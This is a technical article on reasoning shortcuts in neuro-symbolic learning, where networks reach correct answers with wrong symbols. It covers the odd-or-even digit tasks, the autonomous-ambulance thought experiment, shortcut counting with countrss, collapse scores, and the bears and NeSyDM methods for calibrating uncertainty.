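In their main example, the task is to output 1 if the sum of two handwritten digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the learned rule subtracts the second symbol from the first. Two even digits give 0 − 0 = 0, two odd digits give 1 − 1 = 0, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1 − 0 = 1, all of which are correct. But a 4 followed by a 3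 gives 0 − 1 = −1, which isn't a valid answer. Renaming the symbols can't fix this, because five digits share each symbol.

Joint shortcuts can be far more numerous than ordinary ones. For a small version of the task with all pairs in the data, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 111,000 joint ones. (They describe it as using the digits 0 to 4, but the figures match the four digits 0 to 3.)

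The larger number is easy to reconstruct. A shared digit reader fits the data as long as it never gives an even digit and an odd digit the same symbol. There are 12 such readers that use two symbols, 48 that use three and 24 that use all four. The rule is a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of symbols. A reader with two symbols uses only four entries, so the other 12 can contain anything. Adding up the possibilities gives

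$$12 \cdot 2^{12} + 48 \cdot 2^{7} + 24 \cdot 2^{0} = 55{,}320.$$

If we count each solution again with the two digit positions swapped, the total doubles to 110,640. Of these, 48 are correct up to renaming and reordering, which leaves 110,592 that are not.

Most of these joint shortcuts differ from one another only in rule entries that the system never uses. Without such duplicates, 120 joint shortcuts remain, about twice the number of ordinary ones. The unused entries have no effect while the network and the rules are used together, but they matter if someone wants to read the rules or combine them with another network.

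### What the trained systems learned

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several systems on adding two digits and on the odd-or-even task, with all pairs of digits in the data. DeepProbLog received the correct program. The others had to learn the rules as well as the symbols, with no labels for either. The table shows average F1 scores out of 100 for DeepProbLog and three of the others. To score the rules, the researchers matched the learned symbols to the digits as well as possible, then tested the rules on the true digits.

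| System | Addition: answers | Addition: symbols | Addition: rules | Odd or even: answers | Odd or even: symbols | Odd or even: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | given | 99 | 43 | given |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 7 | 52 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, probabilistic version | 91 | 92 | 90 | 99 | 7 | 50 |

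The addition results show that a system can learn symbols and rules together. Addition has no joint shortcuts when the same reader handles both digits. For example, a reader that merged 3 and 4 would give 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 the same sum.

Even so, the concept bottleneck succeeded on addition only with a small extra loss term that affects how it spreads probability over the symbols. Without this term, its answers still scored 98, but its symbols fell to 74 and its rules to 37. The theorem excludes split probabilities only if the learned rule layer meets the extremality condition, which may be why the model got symbols and rules wrong on a task without shortcuts.

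A symbol score of 7 on the odd-or-even task is about what a network would get if it learned only whether a digit is odd. If it outputs one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd digits, two of the ten digits have an F1 score of one third and the other eight have zero, so the average is 6.7 out of 100. By a separate measure, both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning used about two of the ten symbols, which also fits this explanation.

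Rule scores near 50 are no better than guessing. A system with two symbols uses only four of the hundred entries in its rule table, so most of the score reflects untrained entries. The rules work within the system, but they would give nearly random answers if applied to correctly read digits.

The correct program raised the symbol score to 43, which is still poor. With a shared reader, about 19.5 million (2 × 5¹⁰) ways of reading the digits are consistent with the correct odd-or-even rule. On a version of CLEVR with three scene classes, the answers scored 99 with or without the program. The symbols scored 25 with it and 19 to 22 without it, and the learned rules scored only 1.

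### Why correct symbols do not guarantee correct rules

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the concept bottleneck on the biased data, leaving out all pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. In some versions they labeled the digits, trained the rule layer directly on true digits and correct answers, or did both.

| Extra supervision | Answers on familiar pairs | Answers on the missing pairs | Rules on the missing pairs |
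|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| Rules | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| Digits | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| Digits and rules | 97 | 97 | 69 |

All the missing pairs have odd sums. A score of 1 means the system labeled nearly all of them even, which is far worse than guessing. A system would do this if it had learned to answer "odd" only when the first digit is odd and the second is even.

Labeling every digit raised the score only to 40. The rule layer has weights for each combination of two digits, and 25 of the 100 combinations never occur in training. Each of these 25 entries can be "odd" or "even" without changing any training answer, so 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, rule tables fit the training data perfectly. Digit labels help the system identify the digits in an unseen pair, but they don't determine whether the answer for that pair is odd or even.

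Missing combinations cause the same problem when two symbols nearly always occur together. If the ground is dry whenever it is windy, a learned rule can use either symbol in place of the other. Labelling both symbols would not show which one the rule should use.

Supervising only the rules did not help either, because the network still did not give them the right digits. The system handled the missing pairs well only with both kinds of supervision. Even then, the rule score of 69 varied widely between runs, so the learned rules were not reliably correct.

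### Spurious programs in semantic parsing

Researchers in semantic parsing, which translates sentences into programs, have long dealt with the opposite problem, where the symbols are correct but the program may be wrong. The system receives an exact description of the world, such as a table or a list of objects, and has to find a program that expresses the sentence. It often learns only from the correct result. A program that gets this result without expressing the sentence is called spurious.

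*From Language to Programs* (2017) studies this in SCONE, a dataset of instructions that change a small world step by step. The training data contain the starting and final states but no programs. If the man in the yellow hat also wears a red shirt, a program that selects the man in the red shirt produces the right result. Training on that program teaches the system that "man in the yellow hat" means a person with a red shirt. One of SCONE's three domains has more than $10^{15}$ well-formed programs, so a search can find many that produce the right result by luck.

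A second scene in which the man with the yellow hat wears a blue shirt would expose the mistake. More inputs can therefore rule out spurious programs, but they cannot rule out a reasoning shortcut that fits every combination of symbols.

*Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) uses this with a dataset that pairs each sentence with four images and asks whether the sentence is true of each. The method accepts a program only if it is right about all four images, which lowers the chance of passing by random guessing from 1/2 to 1/16. Wrong programs often do better than guessing, though. One that checks for "at least two" blue squares instead of "exactly two" fails only on images with three or more. Pasupat and Liang had used a similar idea in 2016, when they showed crowd workers randomly rearranged Wikipedia tables to eliminate spurious programs.

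Later work compares programs across related inputs. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) favor programs that translate the same phrase the same way each time. Like using one reader for all digits, this requires a meaning to stay the same from one example to the next. The method, combined with a formal language better suited to such comparisons, improved on the best earlier result on the Natural Language Visual Reasoning dataset by ten percentage points.

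Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, run all the candidate programs for a sentence on a range of inputs, take a majority vote, and discard programs whose results differ greatly from the rest. This improved existing parsers on the same dataset and on questions about Wikipedia tables. The method works best when the wrong programs contain different mistakes. If most candidates share a mistake, as might happen when a single language model writes them all, the vote could discard the correct program.

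## What a correct answer shows about the model's understanding

When a neuro-symbolic system answers correctly, it is tempting to conclude that its perception network recognizes digits, leaf edges or pedestrians. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The system's answers are correct.
2. The program is correct.
3. Under a correct program, only the right symbols lead to correct answers.

If all three conditions hold, the network must have reported the right symbols. All three hold for some tasks, such as digit addition when the same network reads both digits and all hundred digit pairs appear, but each fails on others. On the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's F1 score for the actions was only 71.4, so many of its answers were wrong. The botanical key that assigns every smooth-edged leaf to species B is an incorrect program. And under the driving rule, which is correct, a network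 can report pedestrians as red lights and still always choose the right action.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the inputs that someone has checked. A network that uses a leaf's species to infer whether its edge is toothed may output the correct symbols for every familiar leaf, but the wrong ones for a smooth-edged variety of a usually toothed species.

In the narrow sense used here, a network understands its symbols if they keep their intended meaning in new inputs and new programs. In their 2023 paper on continual learning, Marconato and colleagues similarly define symbols as having the correct meaning on a data set if the network's most probable symbols are the true ones for every input. Any program then gives the same answers with the network's symbols as with the true ones.

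If a network outputs a wrong symbol, at least one program will give a wrong answer because of it, such as a program that returns the symbols themselves. Correct answers under every possible program would therefore prove that the symbols are right. Testing with a single program gives weaker evidence, because the answer can often be correct even when some symbols are wrong.

### When only the answers matter

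Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is accurate answers that obey the rules on data like the training data, because shortcuts don't affect either property there.

A person who wants to know a leaf's species may not care whether the network identified its edge correctly. An ordinary image classifier doesn't report the edge at all, and few people would call it defective for that.

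But the reply depends on the program staying the same, the data staying familiar and nobody relying on the symbols themselves. People often build neuro-symbolic systems because they want to reuse or read the symbols.

### An ambulance that may pass red lights

In their May 2023 paper on shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the driving network in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

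The network that labels every pedestrian as a red light drives perfectly under the ordinary rule. The emergency program outputs "go" unless the network labels something as a pedestrian. This network never does, so the ambulance always goes, even with a pedestrian in the road.

The opposite shortcut is much less dangerous. A network that reports every red light as a pedestrian also drives perfectly under the ordinary rule. In the ambulance, it would stop at red lights and arrive late, but it would not run anyone over. Both networks have the same perfect training score. The survey by Marconato and colleagues lists how to make training avoid the more dangerous shortcuts first as an open problem.

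The ambulance example is a thought experiment, and it would be difficult to test on real photographs. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* provides no test set of unfamiliar situations for BDD-OIA and no way to generate one, but it provides both for SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes. The clearest early measurements of failed transfer come from simpler tasks.

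### Learning one task after another

In continual learning, a model learns a sequence of tasks and can store only a few examples from earlier ones. Models tend to forget the earlier tasks, so many methods replay the stored examples during later training. In their continual-learning paper, Marconato and colleagues tested whether replay also preserves the meaning of the symbols.

In one of their benchmarks, a version of CLE4EVR, each image shows two rendered objects, and the system has to determine whether they share a shape, a color, both or neither. The ten shapes and ten colors are divided among five tasks, so that each task has two shapes and two colors that appear in no other task. Each task has about 1,100 training images.

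After the fifth task, the researchers tested answers and symbols on all five tasks. They also tested answers on 300 images that pair familiar objects in new ways, such as a red object next to a pink one. The two objects in each of these images differ in both shape and color. All systems in the table use DeepProbLog, and the numbers are percentages correct.

| Method | Training examples with symbol labels | Answers | Symbols | Answers on new pairings |
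|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | None | 44.9 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| DER++ (replay) | None | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 |
| DER++ (replay) | 1% | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| COOL | None | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| COOL | 1% | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

Replay nearly doubled the accuracy of the answers but barely improved the accuracy of the symbols. Symbol accuracy was 11.1%, about what guessing would achieve with ten possible values for each symbol. On the new pairings, the system was wrong more than three quarters of the time, although it had seen all the objects before.

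The network would get roughly this result if, like the network that labeled green objects as gray, it used the same two color names and the same two shape names in every task. Two objects from different tasks would then get different color names half the time and different shape names half the time. The system would correctly report that both color and shape differ for only a quarter of the pairs.

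COOL, the researchers' own method, also keeps the network's symbol predictions for stored examples stable. Without symbol labels, those predictions were not worth preserving. With labels for about 12 images per task, COOL answered 91.1% of the new pairings correctly, so the images were not too hard.

A second benchmark shows that comparing systems by their accuracy on familiar sums can favor the worse one. Its first task contains only the four sums of even digits that have five shortcuts, and its second contains all sums of two odd digits. With digit labels for 10% of the examples, DER++ got 82.1% of the familiar sums right and COOL got 70.7%. On unseen combinations, DER++ got only 5.0% right, while COOL got 57.1%.

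The replay methods often learned to read 4 as 9, which Marconato and colleagues attribute to the similar shapes of the two digits. To get the four even sums right, the network then has to misread the other even digits by five as well. In each training sum, one digit is read five too high and the other five too low, so the errors cancel, as when 4 + 6 becomes 9 + 1. The second task teaches the network to read the odd digits correctly. When it adds an even digit to an odd one, there is no second error to cancel the first, and the result is always wrong by five. DER++ identified 49.4% of the digits correctly, as one would expect if it read only the odd digits correctly.

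The paper also includes a task without shortcuts, where the program helped a lot. The task is to add digits, and it has nine stages, each with two new sums. Using a replay method called DER and no digit labels, DeepProbLog ended with 81.3% of the digits and 68.3% of the sums correct. A concept bottleneck model, which had to learn addition itself, ended with 53.1% and 18.6% using the same replay method, even though it had labels for 10% of the digits. So inferring correct symbols from correct answers can work well in practice when only the right symbols fit.

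### How far symbols lag behind answers

In the May 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog trained on BDD-OIA from answers alone averaged 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the symbols over ten runs. The standard deviation was 0.1 for the action scores but 6.2 for the symbol scores, so networks with nearly identical action scores differed considerably in how well they recognized what was in the scene.

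The researchers also trained a perception network on symbol labels only and added the program afterwards. Its symbol score was much higher, at 60.3, but its action score was lower, at 64.8. As with the digit sums, the system with worse symbols gave better answers. Faulty labels for left turns probably explain some of this, because they lower the measured score of accurate symbols and also introduce errors into a network trained on them.

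Another experiment in the study used only three kinds of digit pair. With the semantic loss, networks trained on the sums scored 99.5 for the answers and 0.0 for the digits, while networks trained on the products of the same pairs scored 100.0 and 76.1. DeepProbLog also scored 100.0 on the products, but only 37.6 on the digits. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on answers with almost any score on symbols.

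These are early results from small networks, but later work has found similar gaps, such as the one Bortolotti and colleagues measured in 2025 on the odd-or-even task.

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, revisited the driving task with an audited set of six symbols and a single stop-or-go answer. They score the network's own output, because working back from the answer to the most probable symbols that fit it would give the network credit for the program's work. In their experiments, extra knowledge about the symbols helped only if it resolved an ambiguity that the answers left open. That supports the view that these networks lack information about the symbols, which better training on the same answers would not supply.

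Models trained on symbol labels can still get symbols wrong. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports results on SDD-OIA for a vision-language model, a large pretrained model that handles images and text. Training on symbol labels raised its symbol accuracy from 0% to 37.33% on familiar kinds of scenes and 31.92% on scenes with unfamiliar combinations of actions. These figures probably count an image as correct only if all 21 symbols are right. If so, and if errors are independent, the model got about 95% of individual symbols right in both cases. Its accuracy would then have dropped very little on the unfamiliar scenes, which is encouraging for symbols that a model learns directly from labels.

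In the same experiments, the researchers randomly corrupted the symbols of a neuro-symbolic system called VLC. The more symbols they corrupted, the less accurate its answers became. Answer accuracy therefore reveals random mistakes in the symbols, but it doesn't reveal shortcuts, because their mistakes are systematic and the program still gets the correct answer from them.

### Explanations and formal proofs

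Shortcuts can also cause trouble when the program and the data stay the same. For example, the car could correctly stop for a pedestrian but give "red light" as the reason. A passenger who can see the street may notice the false explanation, but an investigator with only the car's log cannot.

Marra and colleagues consider neuro-symbolic systems interpretable by design if the reasoning is simple enough and the network and the program attach the same meaning to the symbols. They see a practical benefit, since users can then trace a prediction back to a wrong symbol and correct it. A shortcut makes that harder because the answer is right, and people are most likely to look for a mistake after a wrong answer.

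Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a system has some property, for instance that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians. Researchers can't easily define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so they may use a trained perception network to define it. Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that the proof is then about whatever that network classifies as a pedestrian.

The ambulance's network never reports a pedestrian, so the statement "whenever the network reports a pedestrian, the ambulance stops" has no exceptions. A verifier could prove it, but the proof would cover only what the network reports, and the ambulance would still drive at people. Marra and colleagues likewise note that the guarantees of shields, which are safety layers that block forbidden actions, depend on assumptions about perception.

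Shortcuts are harmless only if no one changes the program or uses the symbols for anything except computing the answer.

### A gem called a pickaxe

A harder case is a network that distinguishes everything it needs to but uses the wrong names. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studied agents that learn from rewards in a small grid world inspired by Minecraft. Each cell is empty or contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door or lava. The agent receives its task as a rule, such as "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", but is not told which item is which. Its perception network has to work that out from the rewards, which increase as the agent gets closer to completing the task.

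These agents earned nearly as much reward as agents that received the true symbols. Agents without the rule generally did much worse.

Suppose an agent must reach the pickaxe and the gem before the door while avoiding the lava. Marconato and colleagues use this task in their survey to show that a network can swap the symbols "gem" and "pickaxe" without reducing the agent's reward, since the agent may collect the two in either order. If the next task were to fetch only the gem, an agent with the same network would go for the pickaxe, at least until new rewards corrected it. The experiments measured rewards only on single tasks, so this failure is a prediction.

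Umili and colleagues also counted the ways of naming the items that leave every reward unchanged. With five items and five names, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible namings. On average, about 27 of them fit the rewards in the simpler group of tasks and six in the harder group, including the correct one. Umili and colleagues call these numbers relatively low, whereas the survey calls them extremely high. They are low as a share of all possible namings, at less than 1%, but about 26 of the 27 are wrong, and the rewards don't distinguish them from the correct one.

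In the task "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", the network can assign the three items' names among them in $3! = 6$ ways. The gem and the empty cell don't matter for the task, so the network can label each of them either "gem" or "empty", which gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ ways. Together these give 24 possible labelings, 23 of them wrong. In half of the 24, the gem and the empty cell share a name. The survey's statement that shortcuts in these tasks only rename symbols is therefore true of the items the task needs, but not of the others.

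Whether a consistent renaming is a misunderstanding depends partly on what the names are for. The survey draws on cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's 1990 distinction between discrimination, which means giving different things different symbols, and identification, which means giving each thing the symbol that stands for it. A network that swaps the symbols for gems and pickaxes can discriminate between the two objects but does not identify them.

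By the narrow definition above, this network has misunderstood its symbols, because a new program that mentions gems will go wrong. But if the network is consistent, the mistake is easy to fix, because one labeled picture of a gem reveals the swap and exchanging the two names corrects it. Bortolotti and colleagues ignore differences in naming when a system learns its own rules, but in a human-written program the names already have meanings.

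Merging two different things under one name is worse than giving each its own wrong name, because no renaming can then separate them. A renaming that looks harmless can also turn into a merger when new inputs arrive. In the task with even digits, each digit had its own wrong name, so a list of five corrections would have fixed everything. Once the network also had to read odd digits, each of those names covered two different digits, and the list no longer worked.

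A low symbol score doesn't distinguish renaming from merging, but a test on new combinations sometimes can. If the CLE4EVR network had only shuffled the ten color names and the ten shape names, its symbol score would also have been around 10%. It could still have compared any two objects correctly, including those in new combinations. Its score of 23.2% on the new combinations shows that it had merged names.

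## How to detect wrong symbols

In CLE4EVR, new pairings of objects revealed the merged names, but such a test requires a trained network and new images whose correct answers are known. Developers can find out before training whether a task allows shortcuts, because that depends only on the program, the data and the remappings a network can learn. After training, they can compare the network's symbols with human labels. Without such labels, they can check whether several networks that answer equally well agree on the symbols.

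### Counting shortcuts with a logic solver

The counting formula goes through every possible remapping, which soon becomes impractical by hand. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* introduces countrss, a tool that uses a model counter to do this. A model counter is software that takes a logical formula and counts the true-or-false assignments to its variables that make the formula true.

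In countrss, a remapping is a table of zeros and ones. Each row stands for a true value, such as "red light" or "no red light", and each column for a value the network can report. A 1 means that the network reports the column's value when the row's value is true. The formula requires every true value to lead to exactly one reported value, and the program to derive the correct answer from the reported symbols for every combination in the training data. Each solution is a remapping that fits the data. One solution is the correct reading, so a count above 1 means that shortcuts exist.

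In their survey, Marconato and colleagues give two such tables for the driving rule. One swaps red lights and pedestrians, which fits the data because both mean stop. The other never outputs "pedestrian", which fails once the data include a pedestrian at a green light.

The tool assumes that the input determines the true symbols and that the program gives one answer for each combination of symbols. It also limits how the reported symbols can depend on the true ones, to keep the formula from becoming too large. With this limit, the table for 21 yes-or-no symbols has 42 × 42 = 1,764 entries. An unrestricted remapping would need 21 output bits for each of about two million combinations, or 44 million variables.

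This limit can hide shortcuts. In the strictest setting, each reported symbol depends on exactly one true symbol. This excludes the network that reports every pedestrian as a red light, because its "red light" depends on both pedestrians and red lights. A count of 1 in this setting therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts in a network that sees the whole street.

Although countrss works on every task in the suite except BDD-OIA, the paper gives counts only for two small tasks with three handwritten bits. The answer is whether all three bits are 1 (AND) in one task and their parity in the other. The counts include the correct reading.

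| Training data | AND | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example | 48 if the answer is yes, 336 if it is no | 192 |

These numbers are easy to reproduce under the strictest setting. There are 3! = 6 ways to match the reported bits with the true ones, and neither program depends on the order. Parity also stays the same if the network flips any two bits, which gives four choices of flips, including no flips, and 6 × 4 = 24 remappings. With a single example, a reported bit can copy its true bit, flip it, always be 0, or always be 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 tables, 48 for each of the eight combinations the network could report. One combination gives "yes" under AND, seven give "no", and four give each parity.

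The paper concludes from the first row that parity is the more ambiguous task, but the ranking depends on the network. If the network can learn any remapping, the earlier formula gives 7⁷ = 823,543 for AND and only 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 for parity. If one shared reader handles each bit separately, only the correct reading fits in both tasks. A count is useful only if its restrictions match those of the network to be trained.

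For larger tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter, which estimates the number of shortcuts within a chosen margin of error and with a chosen probability. Before paying for symbol labels, users can also add them to the formula and count again to see how many shortcuts they would remove. The solver procedure of Takemura and colleagues is a more direct way to prove that no shortcut exists.

### Comparing the symbols with labels

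The most reliable way to check a trained network is to label the symbols in some test inputs by hand and compare them with the symbols the network reports. Accuracy and F1 scores measure how often the network is right. A confusion matrix shows which mistakes it makes, with a row for each true symbol and a column for each reported one. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the "pedestrian" row has a large entry in the "red light" column.

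The suite adds a score for merged symbols, called collapse:

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

Collapse is $1 - p/m$, where $p$ is the number of distinct symbols, or combinations of symbols, that the network outputs on the test set. The number that could appear is $m$, which in practice includes those that occur in the test set as true symbols or as network outputs. A network that labels ten digits with only three values has a collapse of 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

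The table shows average results over ten runs for two neuro-symbolic systems trained only on answers. In Kand-Logic, a system must decide whether sets of colored shapes follow the same pattern.

| Task | System | F1 for answers | F1 for symbols | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Even and odd sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | 0.69 |
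| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | 0.00 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 0.86 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 0.81 |

The collapse of 0.70 on the sums matches the three-value solutions that the equations allow. On Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse, but their symbol score was about chance level for three colors and three shapes.

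Collapse does not detect such failures because it measures how many symbols a network uses, not whether it uses them correctly. As Marconato and colleagues note in the survey, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 uses both symbols, so its collapse is zero even though every symbol is wrong.

In a similar experiment on the parity of four handwritten bits, with a separate reader for each position, DeepProbLog got 99% of the answers right but only 51% of the bits, and its collapse was 0.01. Most networks probably swapped 0 and 1 at two of the four positions, which leaves the parity unchanged. The paper's explanation is that training doesn't favor the correct reading over the swapped one. But if some runs had read every bit correctly and others had swapped every bit, their scores would have been near 100% and near 0%, and the standard deviation was only 6 percentage points. Separate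 confusion matrices for each position would reveal swaps at two positions, which would look like guessing in a matrix that pools all four.

Collapse can also be low when a network merges symbols, because a symbol counts as used even if the network predicts it only once. A network that reads 991 of 1,000 digits as 4 and uses each other value once has a collapse of zero. This may explain DeepProbLog's results on a task with two equations and eight digits. Its collapse was 0.01, but its symbol accuracy was 11% and its F1 score was 3, which suggests that it read most digits as one or two values.

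The researchers also tried the ambulance's emergency rules on SDD-OIA. DeepProbLog's score for the actions fell from 80 to 62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 82 to 72. This kind of test needs correct answers under the new rules but no symbol labels. But the drop doesn't show which symbols are wrong, and ordinary recognition errors may account for part of it.

### When trained networks disagree

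Developers can look for wrong symbols without any labels by training several networks from different starting points and comparing their symbols. If two networks with perfect answers differ on whether an image shows a pedestrian, correct answers alone do not determine that symbol. For example, Gao and Jiang's networks matched every count of cats but differed on individual photographs.

In practice, networks rarely get every answer right, so some disagreement comes from ordinary errors on difficult images. A consistent pattern of disagreement is stronger evidence of wrong symbols, for example if one network outputs "red light" wherever another outputs "pedestrian".

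Agreement between the networks, however, does not prove that their symbols are correct. They may all have learned the same shortcut because it is the easiest one to learn, as when several replay methods learned to read 4 as 9.

### Training networks to disagree

An ensemble is more informative if its members have a reason to find different shortcuts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train one network after another, rewarding each for correct answers and for symbols that differ from those of the networks before it. Their method is called bears, short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts". Network number $t$ maximises

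$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \text{KL}\Bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Bigr) + \gamma_2\, H\bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards the correct answer. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's symbol probabilities are from the ensemble's average. The third is the entropy of the network's symbol probabilities, which is higher when they are spread more evenly across symbols. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ control how much the second and third terms count relative to the first.

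The ensemble averages its members' predictions. Suppose one network reports both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another reports both as "pedestrian". For either input, each network is certain, but their average gives each of the two symbols a probability of one half. Both networks recognise green lights, so their average remains certain about them. If every member answers perfectly, the average does too.

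Covering every possible reading could in theory take as many networks as there are remappings that fit the data. Marconato and colleagues found that five to ten are enough in practice, and that even two can help if they disagree strongly. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks.

To test whether the probabilities deserve trust, they measured the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

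$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions. A network that is always 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has an error of 50%.

One task, MNIST-Half, uses a few sums of the digits 0 to 4, chosen so that the answers determine only the meaning of 0. The table gives the calibration error for the symbols, in percent. The Laplace approximation, a standard method for reducing overconfidence, uses small variations of a single trained network.

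| Added method | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 71 | 70 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 64 | 64 | 69 |
| Laplace approximation | 65 | 59 | 55 |
| bears | 37 | 38 | 36 |

Ordinary ensembles barely helped Logic Tensor Networks, presumably because their members mostly agreed on the same wrong digits. With bears, the ensemble was rightly uncertain about every digit except 0. Checking confidence in the answers would not have revealed the wrong digits, since DeepProbLog's calibration error for the answers was only 2%.

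The absolute values are puzzling because DeepProbLog read about 43% of the digits correctly, so even with complete confidence its calibration error should have been 57%, not 69%. The researchers may have computed the two measures on different quantities. All methods received the same treatment, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the absolute values.

On the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, bears reduced DeepProbLog's average calibration error from 84% to 58%, which is still large. Bears also does not correct the symbols. In a later rerun on MNIST-Half, symbol accuracy was 42.8% without bears and 43.3% with it. Training needs no symbol labels, but choosing the two weights by their effect on calibration requires some labels to measure it.

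### Why separate probabilities cannot express the doubt

A single network could in principle indicate its own uncertainty, but most neuro-symbolic systems give each symbol a separate probability. For example, the exclusive-or of an image of a 1 followed by an image of a 0 is 1, which fits both the correct reading (1, 0) and the swapped reading (0, 1). A network that cannot distinguish the intended reading from the other should give each a probability of one half.

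With separate probabilities, it would have to give each bit a 50% chance of being 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0) would then each have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both lead to the wrong answer, so the correct answer would have a probability of only 0.5.

More generally, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the two bits are 1. The probability of the wrong answer is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

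which is zero only if one bit is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0. The loss therefore pushes the network to commit to one reading, even though the data give no reason to prefer it. An ensemble avoids this by averaging the probabilities of whole combinations. If it averaged each bit separately and then multiplied, the 0.25 would return.

The same arithmetic applies to driving. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing at a green light, and the network gives "pedestrian" and "red light" independent probabilities of 50% each. It then gives a 25% probability that neither is present and the car can go.

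A network that gives each symbol a separate probability can still express some uncertainty. For example, if it gives "red light" a probability of 1, it can give "pedestrian" any probability without affecting the answer. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) proves that such networks can express uncertainty about their shortcuts only in very limited settings. It also finds that allowing dependence between symbols is not enough by itself, because the design of the neural network matters too.

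Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires deny that separate probabilities are a problem, and trace the criticism to a non-standard version of the semantic loss that leaves out negative examples. In their experiments, separate probabilities even helped training avoid the winner-take-all effect. That is a reasonable defence of how such networks learn, but a network with separate probabilities still can't express doubt between two whole readings, by the calculation above, however it was trained.

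### Filling in symbols one at a time

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* introduces NeSyDM, which lets a single network represent such uncertainty. It uses masked diffusion, which starts with every symbol hidden and fills them in step by step. At each step, the network takes the image and the symbols already filled in as input, and outputs separate probabilities for each remaining symbol.

In the exclusive-or example, the network can set the first bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, then always set the second bit to the opposite value. Half the samples are (1, 0), half are (0, 1), and all give the right answer. For its final prediction, the system draws many samples, runs the program on each and takes the most common answer.

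Because the true symbols aren't available in training, the system samples symbols that fit the known answer, hides some of them, and trains the network to restore them. A second part of the loss rewards correct answers, and a third rewards spreading probability over different symbols. In one version, the third part covers only combinations of symbols that give the correct answer. This restriction requires a compact representation of the program.

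The following table compares NeSyDM with DeepProbLog alone and DeepProbLog with bears. The first two number columns show the percentage correct for both digit tasks and F1 scores for BDD-OIA. For the digit tasks, NeSyDM is the version just described.

| Task | System | Answers | Symbols | Calibration error of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 |
| MNIST-Half | bears | 99.2 | 43.3 | 36.8 |
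| MNIST-Half | NeSyDM | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 |
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 |
| Even and odd sums | bears | 92.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 |
| Even and odd sums | NeSyDM | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| BDD-OIA | bears | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 |
| BDD-OIA | NeSyDM | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |

NeSyDM's probabilities are much better calibrated on the digit tasks, but this depends on the version. When the loss rewarded spreading probability over all combinations, including those with wrong answers, the calibration error on MNIST-Half was 37.9%, no better than with bears.

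The higher symbol accuracy is harder to explain, because the answers in these tasks cannot show which reading is correct. It must come from something else, such as how the network spreads its probability, and may not carry over to other tasks. It also helped little with unfamiliar sums. NeSyDM got 28.3% of them right on MNIST-Half, compared with 6.3% for bears, and almost none on the even and odd sums.

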